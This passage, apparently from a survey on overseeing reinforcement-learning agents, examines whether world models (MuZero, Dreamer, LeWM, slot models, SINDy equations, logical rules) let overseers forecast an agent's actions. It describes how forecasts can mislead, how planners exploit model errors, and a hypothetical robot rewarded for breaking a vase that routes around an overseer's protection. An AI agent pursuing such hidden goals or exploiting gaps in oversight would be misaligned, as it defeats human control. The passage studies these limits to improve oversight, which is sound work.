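In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model predicts value. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

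They began with the agents' own behaviour, which should be the easiest case because it produced the training data. Predictions for the next step or two were almost perfect, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon they tested, which was also the length over which the models had trained (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the one policy that the loss covers.

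Next, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This effect seemed to grow with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

They also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

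He and colleagues saw this as a problem for planning, since a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. It is less of a problem for an overseer's forecasts, which are usually about things the agent is likely to do, because the model is most reliable about those. But the model is least reliable about unusual plans, which an overseer has most reason to check. If an overseer keeps a copy of the model while the agent goes on learning, the copy will probably also become less accurate about that agent.

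To test how much the errors matter, He and colleagues let the planner search without the policy prior, treating all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend on the dynamics network. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

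With the policy prior switched back on, search improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than it would have with a perfect model. In Breakout, it couldn't beat the prior. In a further test on Cart Pole, the rollouts that the search tried had smaller value errors when the prior guided it. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

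This suggests that MuZero's planning may sometimes add little when the policy prior already strongly favors one move. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero played Atari games well with one simulation per move, in effect choosing moves from the prior alone. An agent run this way has no plan for an overseer to extract. In Go, by contrast, more search kept improving play, even at ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with about a tenth of a second per move.

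He and colleagues tested the plain version of MuZero on small problems, and they caution that their results may not carry over to agents with extra terms in the loss. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added decoders to the models to view the latent states as pictures. They too found that errors grew as the models ran further ahead, and that the models were worse in the Atari games than in the board games.

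They also explain that MuZero still plays so well because its search averages many predicted values, so errors partly cancel when some predictions are too high and others too low. In Go, averaging over 15 steps of a rollout gave much smaller errors than using a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a fixed range. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of passes. An overseer who reads only one branch of the search tree doesn't benefit from the averaging.

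Some branches contain impossible futures. MuZero checks for illegal moves only in the real position, and it keeps searching after an imagined game ends. In one Gomoku tree, Guei and colleagues found a stone placed on an occupied point, and a branch where White completed five in a row after Black had already won. This didn't harm MuZero's play, because the predicted values still correctly showed a win for Black. But someone who read the branch as a forecast would expect White to get five in a row.

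### Two paths with the same value

An agent's values might seem to offer another way to read its plan, since they sum up everything it expects to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show why this doesn't work. Their agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, with no world model. It starts at a fork, where it can go up or down, and then chooses up or down once more:

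- After going up, a second "up" earns 2 and a second "down" earns 1.
- After going down, a second "down" earns 2 and a second "up" earns 1.

The first move earns nothing, so going up and going down at the fork are both worth 2. Someone told that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. The robot's room has the same problem, because the route that breaks the vase and the route that doesn't are both worth 4.

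It is also impossible to tell from a value alone when rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with a discount factor of 0.95. One path leads to four coins worth 1 point each, and the other to a single treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. The paths are very different, but their values are similar, at 3.52 and 3.26 respectively.

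Yau and colleagues prove that no method can recover what the agent expected from its values alone. They also conclude that no method applied after training can recover it, which goes further than their proof. An overseer who has the agent's policy and an accurate simulator can run the agent forward. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about trained agents, does this because it requires no retraining.

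But a simulation shows what the agent will do, which may not be what it expected. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent overestimated the risk that another card would take it over 21, so it stopped too early. Simulating the game with the real odds wouldn't reveal that mistaken belief.

### Belief maps

One remedy is to record the expected path during training. Alongside the values, the agent learns a *belief map* H(s, a), a table with one entry for every possible state and action. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to be in that state and take that action later if it takes action a in state s now. Visits further in the future count for less, just as later rewards do.

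The usual Q-learning rule nudges a value towards the reward just received plus the value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the size of the nudge, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest value there. The rule for the belief map is the same, with a marker in place of the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

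The marker 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 in the entry for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. In the fork problem, with no discount, the maps end up like this:

| State and action | Reward | Map for going up | Map for going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fork, down | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper state, up | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper state, down | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower state, up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
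| Lower state, down | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each map by the rewards and adding up gives 2 in both cases. The values are identical, but the maps show different paths.

Yau and colleagues prove that this always works for agents that store their values in a table. If R is the table of rewards, and H·R means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, then H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) throughout training. The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equation holds at the start. If it holds before an update, then multiplying the new map by R gives

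(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*)],

which is exactly the new value. So the map can't drift away from the values that drive the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action.

They tested the method on blackjack, Cart Pole and Taxi, a grid world where the agent collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. In blackjack, with a hand of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map showed that the agent planned to keep taking cards until it had a high total. In Taxi, the maps at first overlaid several possible routes, then narrowed to the shortest one as the taxi got closer. At one point, the maps for the two best actions showed two equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in the fork problem.

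Unlike MuZero's latent states, a belief map meets the first of the four conditions, because its entries refer to states that people have defined. If those states include the vase, the map for the upper route will contain a broken vase even though breaking it doesn't affect the reward. The drawback of belief maps is their size. For Cart Pole, Yau and colleagues had to divide the possible situations into 162 coarse bins, and the network that produced the maps still needed 648 outputs. A table for full Sokoban would need an entry for every arrangement of four boxes and the player.

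The guarantee also disappears when deep networks replace the tables. The networks start from random weights, so the equation fails at the first step of the proof. Starting them at zero wouldn't be enough, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for others. In the tests, the maps from deep networks still looked sensible, but Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could make people think an agent has an intention it doesn't have, and lead them to take harmful action to correct it. To make the method scale, they suggest building the map from human concepts instead of full states. A chess agent's map might then show that it expects to pin a knight.

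Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, point out that a belief map adds up visits over the whole future and so doesn't show when they will happen. Their method learns a separate prediction for each future step, such as the probability that a chosen event will occur three moves from now. For the upper route, it would show the robot reaching the red square on the third move. It makes these predictions directly, without running a world model step by step, so errors don't build up along a rollout. They prove that the predictions converge to the correct values, but again only for tabular methods. The overseer also has to choose the events before training the predictor, so if they forget to include the vase, the predictions won't cover it.

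## Latent predictions decoded into pictures and objects

Belief maps are readable because people define the states being counted, but a robot's camera can produce too many different images to list. Many such agents compress each image into a latent state, as MuZero does. Some also train a *decoder*, a network that turns latent states back into pictures, so an overseer can see the future the model predicts.

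### What a decoded Dreamer run shows

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series, which began with *Dream to Control* (2019). Dreamer's training cycles through three jobs:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it sees, does and earns.
2. It trains a world model on that record. An encoder turns images into latent states, a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from an action, and other networks predict the reward and reproduce the image.
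3. It trains its policy on rollouts of the model, with a value network to estimate the rewards beyond the end of each rollout.

The third job doesn't need pictures. The second version of Dreamer, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), doesn't decode any for this job, so it can simulate 2,500 runs in parallel on a single graphics processor. It also keeps the world model fixed while it trains the policy. The decoder matters in the second job because it forces the latent states to keep what the pictures show.

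In MuZero, a broken vase and an intact one can share a latent state without increasing the training loss. In Dreamer, sharing a latent state increases the loss, because one latent state can't decode into two different pictures. But the increase may be tiny. Suppose the vase covers 20 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, each of them has the value 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken, and both cases are equally common. If both cases share a latent state, the decoder minimizes its squared error by predicting 0.5 for each of these pixels. The error is then 0.25 on each of the 20 pixels, but only about 0.001 averaged over the whole image. So training pushes the model only weakly to encode whether the vase is broken.

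Once trained, Dreamer picks each action without searching, so an overseer who wants to see further ahead has to run the policy in the world model for several steps and decode each latent state into a picture. The pictures show what the policy would do inside the model, not a plan the agent found by searching.

Dreamer's predictions are also partly random, so each decoded run is only one sample. If one run in ten crosses the red square, an overseer who watches five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no crossing. With 20 runs, the chance is still 12%.

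Decoded runs can look impressive without revealing much about the agent. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, people carried out Minecraft tasks inside the learned model. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) decodes a robot model's predictions only for inspection, and in one case the model predicts that a light will change when the robot toggles its switch. In both papers the model received the actions from outside, so the results test the model as a simulator and don't show whether anyone could forecast which actions the agent would choose.

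### Models with no decoder

TD-MPC2, another widely used agent, has no decoder. It learns to predict rewards, values and its encoder's output for the next observation. To choose an action, it samples many action sequences, runs them through the model, and samples again around the best ones.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) can do without rewards as well. If z_t is the encoder's output at time t and f is the dynamics network, training minimises

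‖f(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + a penalty.

LeWorldModel (LeWM), a recent JEPA, uses a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. Without it, the encoder could turn every image into the same vector, making the predictions perfect but useless. To plan, LeWM encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the goal's.

| | Learns to reproduce pictures | Learns from reward | How it chooses actions |
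|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | policy trained on imagined runs |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | search, helped by a learned policy and values |
| LeWM | no | no | search for a latent state close to the goal's |

LeWM is in one way easier to oversee than the other two, because a person supplied its goal as a picture. But the planner only tries to match the encoded version of that picture. If the encoding leaves out vases, showing an intact vase in the goal picture won't stop the robot from breaking the real one.

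### Adding a decoder afterwards

Researchers can still train a decoder for such a model once everything else is trained. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) did this for a planner they built on top of LeWM. The planner proposes 25 actions in five blocks, runs them through the model, and revises the plan three times. It then carries out the first block and starts again. The planning happens in vectors of 192 numbers. The decoder lets people see what those vectors contain and has no effect on control.

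Bansal and colleagues trained decoders for TwoRooms, where an agent has to reach a target by going through a doorway, and PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The TwoRooms decoder was nearly exact, with a squared error 324 times smaller than that of always guessing the average image. For PushT, the error was 7.1 times smaller on frames held back from training and 3.7 times smaller on a fresh set of 256 frames. The decoded PushT images are clear enough to locate the block and the pusher, but too blurry to show fine detail.

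To tell bad decoding from bad prediction, they compare three pictures: the real scene, the real scene after encoding and decoding, and the imagined scene. If the first two match and the third differs, the world model's prediction was wrong. They attribute any difference between the first two to the decoder, but the encoder could also be the cause, in which case a better decoder wouldn't help.

In one TwoRooms run, the first two pictures matched throughout. The imagined scene was accurate for the first block of actions, but the imagined agent then got stuck against the dividing wall. The real agent went through the doorway and reached the target, so an overseer who trusted the decoded plan would have wrongly forecast failure. In PushT, the errors grew gradually instead.

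An earlier version of LePlanner shows how an agent can keep making good plans without completing one. Bansal and colleagues trained it to reach the goal at the end of its five-block plan. When it replanned after every block, the deadline moved back each time, and it often stopped short of the goal, even though anyone reading its plans would have repeatedly seen it about to arrive. It succeeded in 52% of PushT trials this way, compared with 88% when it carried out whole plans.

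They fixed this by training it to arrive as early as in the recorded examples. The new version replanned after every block and averaged 94.5% over eleven draws of test tasks.

### What the pictures leave out

Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, trained a model called LeWAM on robot tasks with moving distractors in view. The distractors, which had no effect on the task, were a dot and a sliding bar in PushT and two wobbling grey boxes in the other five tasks. The boxes were larger than the objects the robot had to handle.

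Hegde and colleagues then trained a decoder on the finished model. In the imagined PushT runs, the T-shaped block was in the right place, though its rotation was blurry, and the distractors were almost completely gone. In a block-lifting task, the grey boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. They think the decoder made up the misplaced boxes.

If the decoded picture shows nobody on the red square, the model may be predicting that the square will be empty, or it may not represent people at all. If the picture shows someone there, the decoder may have added a person the model didn't predict.

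To check whether the distractors were missing from each model's latent states, Hegde and colleagues fitted linear probes to those states and measured how much of the variation in the distractors' positions they explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. LeWAM scored 0.00 over the six tasks, so the distractors were missing from its latent states, at least in any form that a linear probe could find. A version of Dreamer that, unlike LeWAM, learned to reproduce pictures scored 0.81 on the lifting task but no more than 0.23 on the others. Training with a picture decoder evidently doesn't guarantee that the latent states keep everything in the picture.

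Even a perfect picture wouldn't show what the agent uses. Dreamer's policy might ignore a vase that decodes perfectly, and LePlanner learns to bring all 192 numbers closer to the goal's, including any that don't visibly change the picture.

Planners also exploited errors in these models' predictions. When Hegde and colleagues let the planners search freely over raw actions, success fell to between 3% and 8% for every model. LeWAM did much better when the search was limited to actions its own policy might produce, reaching 98% on the lifting task.

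### Does the agent rely on its predictions?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, asked whether agents that succeed at a task have actually learned how their environment works. They call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two requirements once it has seen enough of an episode:

1. f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}. Predicting the result of an action gives the same latent state as taking the action and encoding what happens.
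2. If two latent states are equal, the real states behind them are equal too.

A model that represents the broken vase and the intact vase in the same way fails the second requirement. Even a faithful model could be hard to read, because its numbers may not have labels.

In a test on three simple control tasks, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM each received a recorded sequence of actions and predicted the latent states that would follow, without seeing new observations. The score was the share of variation in the true latent states that these predictions explained.

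High rewards often went with poor predictions. In CartPole, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it on a cart, a version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true velocities earned a reward of 865 but scored 5% on predictions 30 steps ahead. A version given the exact state of the cart and pole earned about the same reward, 878, and scored 83% on predictions. An overseer couldn't have told from the rewards which version had a model worth decoding.

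Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with the dynamics network alone to find out where the agent's skill came from. Performance held up when the predictions were accurate, but dropped sharply for the agents that learned Pendulum and CartPole from images. Those agents' other networks had been compensating for a bad world model, so decoded runs from that model would have been a poor guide to what the agents did.

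With the exact state as input, LeWM solved CartPole and had a prediction score of 99.9% at 30 steps, so the paper's abstract goes a little too far in saying that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. The failures came mostly from learning from images. Velocity was one of the main problems, as probes recovered positions well but velocities less accurately. A decoded picture of a swinging pole could therefore look right while the model was wrong about the pole's speed, and the next few pictures would then be wrong.

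Decoding the present state accurately doesn't show how good the predictions are. In one check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the dynamics while leaving the state readable. Probes still decoded the state perfectly, but the agent's reward fell.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, looked for a subtler failure, memorisation. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 agents, in seven set-ups, to swing up a pendulum. They compared the agents' predicted paths with those of a "memoriser", which finds the most similar recorded situation and copies what came next. Their score is 1 for a perfect path and 0 for one no better than predicting that nothing moves.

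Ten steps ahead, the standard set-up scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28, and TD-MPC2 was significantly better in six of the seven set-ups. At 25 steps, it was not reliably better than predicting no movement. The scoring also partly ignores timing, so a model can score well by predicting the right path at the wrong speed.

The researchers then changed the latent states directly, as if the pendulum had been in a different position, and compared the predicted effect with a simulator's. In the standard set-up, the error ten steps later was 1.61 times the size of the real effect, whereas predicting no effect would have given an error of 1. At ten and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 in every set-up. Francisco and colleagues caution that their method might miss dynamics that the model encodes nonlinearly.

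This is a reason for overseers to be cautious about testing hypotheticals. A model might predict familiar paths quite well, yet make misleading predictions when someone edits its latent state to see what would happen if a door were shut.

### Training latent states to be easier to read

Chung and colleagues made MuZero readable by penalising errors in its predicted pictures. Other changes to training can also help, even when readability isn't their main aim.

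LeWM learns only to predict the next latent state, while LeWAM also learns to work out earlier states, infer which action connected two images, and choose actions. Linear probes on LeWAM's latent states explained 80% of the variation in the positions of the robot and the objects it handled, compared with 62% for LeWM. Removing any one of LeWAM's four training tasks made its latent states harder to read in all three robot tasks that Hegde and colleagues checked.

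But only information that mattered to the task became easier to read from LeWAM. RecWAM, which learns to predict compressed images, may be the better model in that comparison for an overseer. Probes on RecWAM explained 78% of the variation in task objects and 73% in distractors. Its policy did slightly worse than one trained without a world model, and Hegde and colleagues suspect that this was because RecWAM had used capacity to reproduce images.

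Another option is to give the model the missing information. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added true velocities to the images in CartPole, the error in reading velocity from TD-MPC2 fell from about 11% to 2% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For DreamerV3 it only fell from 9.5% to 8.1%, and its predictions got worse. This approach also requires the designers to know in advance what the overseer will need.

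### Slots

*Object-centric* models divide the latent state into *slots*, each meant to hold one object. For the robot's room, one slot might hold the robot, another the box and a third the vase. Nobody has to label the objects. Most of these models use a method called Slot Attention, which Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, describe roughly as follows:

1. A network turns the image into features for each small region.
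2. Each region divides its attention among the slots, so the slots compete for it. If a region matches two slots with scores of 3 and 1, the first gets e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, of its attention.
3. Each slot updates itself using the regions it won. These steps can repeat several times.
4. A decoder turns each slot into a small picture and a mask showing where it belongs. Together these have to reproduce the whole image.

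Slots tend to represent whole objects because the parts of an object are easiest to describe together. But slots have no names or fixed order, so slot 2 could be the box in one image and the vase in the next. To keep the slots consistent, some systems start each new frame from the previous frame's slots. An overseer can look at a slot's mask to see which object it represents, but the mask may not show what role the object plays. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) gives the example of an "apple" slot that could stand for the fruit, the company or any round object.

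It can also be hard to tell which slots matter. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) used probes and found nearly all the useful information about actions in one slot, or in two when there were more than eight slots.

A world model made of slots must predict how an action changes each object. If the robot moves left, its slot should change, the box's slot should change only if the robot is pushing it, and the vase's slot should usually stay the same. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, which combines the action with each slot separately, giving every object its own version of the action. An alternative that passed all the objects through a single action vector performed poorly.

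COMET then runs the same kind of search as MuZero, with 50 passes per decision, except that each state in the tree is a set of slots. An overseer could copy the most-visited branch and see where the model predicts each object will be after every move.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) presents ObjectZero, which also uses tree search but calculates the effect of every object on every other. Slot-MPC starts from the actions its policy suggests and adjusts them to bring the predicted slots closer to those of a goal image. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, which trains its policy on imagined runs, as Dreamer does, so it has no plan from a search to read.

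| System | How the action enters the model | How the agent chooses actions | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | combined with each slot separately | tree search | maps of predicted slots, relevance scores |
| ObjectZero | included in the calculation for each slot and pair of slots | tree search | maps of slots in real images |
| Slot-MPC | added to every slot | adjusts the policy's suggestion to approach a goal image | quality of predicted pictures |
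| STICA | a separate input alongside the slots | policy trained on imagined runs | maps of what the networks attend to |

### How well the slot systems work

Slots seem to help on some tasks and make little difference on others. COMET had the best average score early in training across eight tasks, but it did not beat the other methods at lifting a block, probably because its encoder sometimes merged the block with the background. ObjectZero performed about as well as a similar agent without slots on both of its tasks. STICA did best on most tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses with obstacles, averaging 12.4 points to DreamerV3's 10.2. (Safety Gym also counts safety failures, but Nishimoto and Matsubara compared only the rewards.)

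Slot-MPC succeeded in 64% of trials at pressing a button, 52% at pulling a lever, 42% at stacking and 22% at a task called Square. DreamerV3's success rates on the same tasks were 64%, 56%, 30% and 0%. On the first two tasks, Slot-MPC's policy did exactly as well without any search, so planning did not improve its success rate. Spieler and colleagues report that the robot often got visually close to the goal without pressing the button all the way. A forecast of object positions could easily miss such a small difference.

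The evidence that people can understand these agents is thin. COMET gives each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight the policy and value networks give it. The scores were often highest for the agent or its target. But in a shooting game the value network gave a high score to a piece of background, and in a task about comparing objects' properties its scores for both the agent and the target were wrong. The predicted slots were mostly accurate, but in one task they became unreliable when objects got close together, which is when an overseer would most want to know what happens next.

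STICA's value network attended almost entirely to the target, while its policy network also attended to other objects. An agent might attend to an obstacle whether it is about to steer around it or drive into it, so this sensible-looking pattern doesn't show which it will do. The same problem affects *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022), which judged its agents interpretable because their attention patterns matched the researchers' intuitions about the game.

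None of these papers tests whether people or an automated monitor can use slots to forecast what an agent will do, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Chung and colleagues' Sokoban experiment would be easy to adapt for this. One forecaster would see only the current image, another would also see the predicted slots, and the difference in their accuracy would show how much the slots help.

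### Tracking every object without knowing the goal

Suppose such a test went perfectly, and an overseer of the robot in the small room could read this forecast, with a vase standing on the red square:

| Move | Robot | Box | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. left | on the target | not moved | intact |
| 2. up | top right corner | not moved | intact |
| 3. left | on the red square | not moved | broken |
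| 4. left | top left corner | not moved | broken |
| 5. down | left of the box | not moved | broken |
| 6. right | where the box was | on the target | broken |

The overseer knows where everything will be, and can stop the robot before the third move. But two different robots could produce this forecast. The first earns points only for the box, so both routes are worth 4 to it, and it happens to break ties by taking the upper route. The second earns 2 extra points for breaking the vase, so the upper route is worth 6 and the lower route 4.

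Now suppose the overseer protects the vase by moving it to the square below the box. The first robot still takes the upper route, and the vase survives. For the second robot, the lower route is now worth 6 and the upper route 4, so it takes the lower route and breaks the vase.

COMET's world model also predicts the reward for each move. On the third move, the first robot's model would predict −1 and the second's +1. These predictions help only if the policy pursues the reward that the model predicts. The overseer could also move the vase's slot inside the model, run the search again, and see whether the robot's route changes. Slots make that edit simple, but the result depends on how well the model predicts edited situations, which TD-MPC2 failed to do with the pendulum.

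## World models written as equations and logical rules

With slots, an overseer can see which object a prediction is about, but the object's dynamics are still hidden in a network's weights. Some researchers build world models whose dynamics are written as equations or rules short enough to read.

### Fitting an equation to recorded steps

The best-known method for equations is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. Someone first chooses a *library* of terms that might belong in the equation, such as speed, speed squared or the sine of an angle. SINDy then looks for coefficients that fit the recorded data while using few of the terms. Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, write this as

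Y = Θ(X) Ξ,

where X holds the recorded states and actions, Θ(X) holds the value of every library term for each of them, Y holds the states that followed, and Ξ holds the coefficients. Most coefficients should end up as zero, because the laws of most physical systems have few terms.

Suppose the robot pushes the box along a slippery floor, where it keeps sliding. The box's speed is v, the push is u, and the true rule for the next speed is v′ = 0.9v + 0.5u. The robot's sensor is off by up to 0.01:

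| v | u | Measured v′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.30 |

With a library of v, u and vu, an ordinary least-squares fit gives

v′ = 0.899v + 0.515u − 0.010vu.

The last term only fits the sensor's errors. SINDy deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold, here 0.05, and fits the remaining terms again:

v′ = 0.899v + 0.500u.

The second fit also restores the coefficient of u to its true value. A reader can now see from the equation that the box keeps about 90% of its speed at each step and that a push of 1 adds half a unit of speed.

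SINDy can't find a term that isn't in its library. In *Learning from Less*, Dixit, Khan and colleagues (2025) used SINDy to model Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Adding trigonometric terms to a library of polynomials reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 1,700.

### SINDy-RL

Zolman and colleagues' system, SINDy-RL, uses such equations to train an agent:

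1. It records some steps in the real environment, often with random actions.
2. It fits an ensemble of equations, each to a different sample of the data. For most tasks, the world model uses the median of each coefficient.
3. It trains a neural-network policy inside the equations.
4. It tries the policy in the real environment, adds the new data and fits the equations again. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
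5. When training is over, it fits another polynomial to the policy itself.

Zolman and colleagues tested SINDy-RL on five simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, making a three-part robot swim, reducing the drag on one cylinder and on a group of three, and protecting a wing from a gust. SINDy-RL needed 10 to 100 times fewer steps in the full simulation than PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a world model. On the wing, this cut training from 185 hours to 14. On the single cylinder, half of the 20 agents beat the best PPO agent, but the worst quarter did badly. The researchers note that the equations can go wrong quickly early in training and give the agent misleading rewards.

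None of the five environments follows polynomial equations, so the learned equations are approximations. The first fit for the pole put its upright balance point in slightly the wrong place. Without further fits, the agent would have learned to steer the pole to that point and would never have balanced the real pole.

In an earlier version of the work, *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) print the final equations for this task. One of them is

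x′ = 1.000x + 0.010ẋ,

which means that the cart's next position is its present position plus its velocity times 0.01 seconds, the time between steps. The equation for the pole's rotation speed ω is longer:

ω′ = ω + 0.148 sin θ − 0.142u cos θ + 0.005xu − 0.007x²u + 0.004xu cos θ.

Here θ is the pole's angle from upright and u is the push on the cart. The last three terms make the effect of a push depend on the cart's position, x. With the pole upright, a push has about 13% more effect at x = −1 than at x = 1. In real mechanics the cart's position makes no difference. A reader who knows some physics can spot this error by reading the equation, but nobody could spot it by reading a neural network's weights.

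Differences between the ensemble's predictions are another warning that a forecast may be unreliable. If a coefficient varies across the ensemble by about 0.01, the prediction varies by about 0.01 times the size of the term it multiplies, so uncertainty grows when the state moves into a range where that term is large. Zolman and colleagues mapped this uncertainty for the pole and found that at first it was low only in a narrow band of states where they had already collected data. An overseer could distrust any forecast that leaves such a band. But all the equations in an ensemble come from the same library, so if the library lacks an important term, their predictions may agree and still be wrong.

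### Readable equations with an unreadable policy

The equations for the cart and pole predict the effect of any push, but the agent's choice of push depends on its policy, a network with 4,674 parameters. The first of the four conditions holds and the second roughly holds, but there is no plan to extract.

An overseer can still simulate the agent by running its policy inside the equations, and every quantity in the resulting forecast has a name. One step of the wing's equations takes a few milliseconds, compared with about 45 seconds for the full simulation. The main risk is that learned equations can drift to absurd values over a long run. Zolman and colleagues reset the simulation whenever this happened during training.

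A policy trained inside accurate equations can still behave differently from one trained in the real environment. Dixit and colleagues fitted equations to 1,000 steps of Lunar Lander, and the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.989 with the real values. But a policy trained inside the equations fired the main engine more often at high altitude than one trained in the real game. Dixit and colleagues attribute this difference to the simplified dynamics.

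SINDy-RL fits a polynomial to the policy, which is meant to make the policy readable. The polynomial has at most 55 coefficients for the pole and 66 terms for the three cylinders, compared with more than 5,000 parameters in the network. The method was supposed to keep only a few terms, but Zolman and colleagues report that the policies "did not end up being sparse". An overseer can calculate the next push by hand from a cubic polynomial with 55 terms, but would struggle to see from it what the agent will do over the next few seconds.

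How well the polynomial matches the network depends on the task. On the pole, its median score was about 1% higher than the network's, and plots of the two policies' actions look similar. On the single cylinder, the network cut drag by 8.7% and the polynomial by 3.7%. The network had learned to switch abruptly between turning the cylinder as hard as possible in one direction and in the other, which a smooth polynomial can't copy well. Small differences between the two policies' actions also compound, because they take the agent into states that the polynomial wasn't fitted to.

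The polynomial scored higher than the network on the three cylinders, including in turbulent conditions that neither had trained on. It also scored about 20% higher on the pole after the researchers had trained the network for too long. These gains are useful to an engineer, but they are a problem for an overseer who wants to use the polynomial to forecast the network, because a copy that scores 20% higher must be acting differently. Equal scores wouldn't prove that the two act alike either, since the robot's two routes also score the same.

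The overseer could avoid the problem by discarding the network and using the polynomial to control the agent. Zolman and colleagues suggest this for devices with little computing power. The overseer would then be reading the policy the agent actually follows, but on the single cylinder this would lose more than half of the drag reduction.

The other difficulty is that the library grows quickly with the number of variables. A quadratic library for n variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 terms, including the constant, so the wing's 318 sensor readings would require 51,040. Zolman and colleagues therefore compressed the readings into two numbers, for which a quadratic library has only six terms, and they suggest using neural networks when compression is harder. But each of the two numbers is a weighted sum of hundreds of readings, so it is harder to interpret than a single reading.

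### Rules with preconditions and effects

Smooth equations suit sliding boxes and swinging poles better than walls, doors and breakable vases. Logical rules can describe sudden changes directly. Each rule lists the facts that must be true before an action, the facts that the action removes and the facts that it adds. With a vase on the red square, the robot's room could have these rules:

| Action | Needs | Removes | Adds |
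|---|---|---|---|
| Enter room | robot in doorway | robot in doorway | robot right of box |
| Go round by the top | robot right of box | robot right of box, vase intact | robot left of box, vase broken |
| Go round by the bottom | robot right of box | robot right of box | robot left of box |
| Push box right | robot left of box, no box on target | no box on target | box on target |

If S is the set of facts that are true now, D the facts removed and A the facts added, the next state is

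S′ = (S \ D) ∪ A.

Everything else stays as it was. A planner looks for a chain of actions in which each one's needs are met and the last one puts the box on the target. One such plan is:

1. Enter room.
2. Go round by the top.
3. Push box right.

An overseer who applies the rules before the robot moves will find "vase broken" in the predicted state after the second action. They could forbid that fact and rerun the planner, which would then choose the bottom route. But if the person who wrote the second rule forgot about the vase, the plan would look harmless and the vase would still break.

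### Rules with invented concepts

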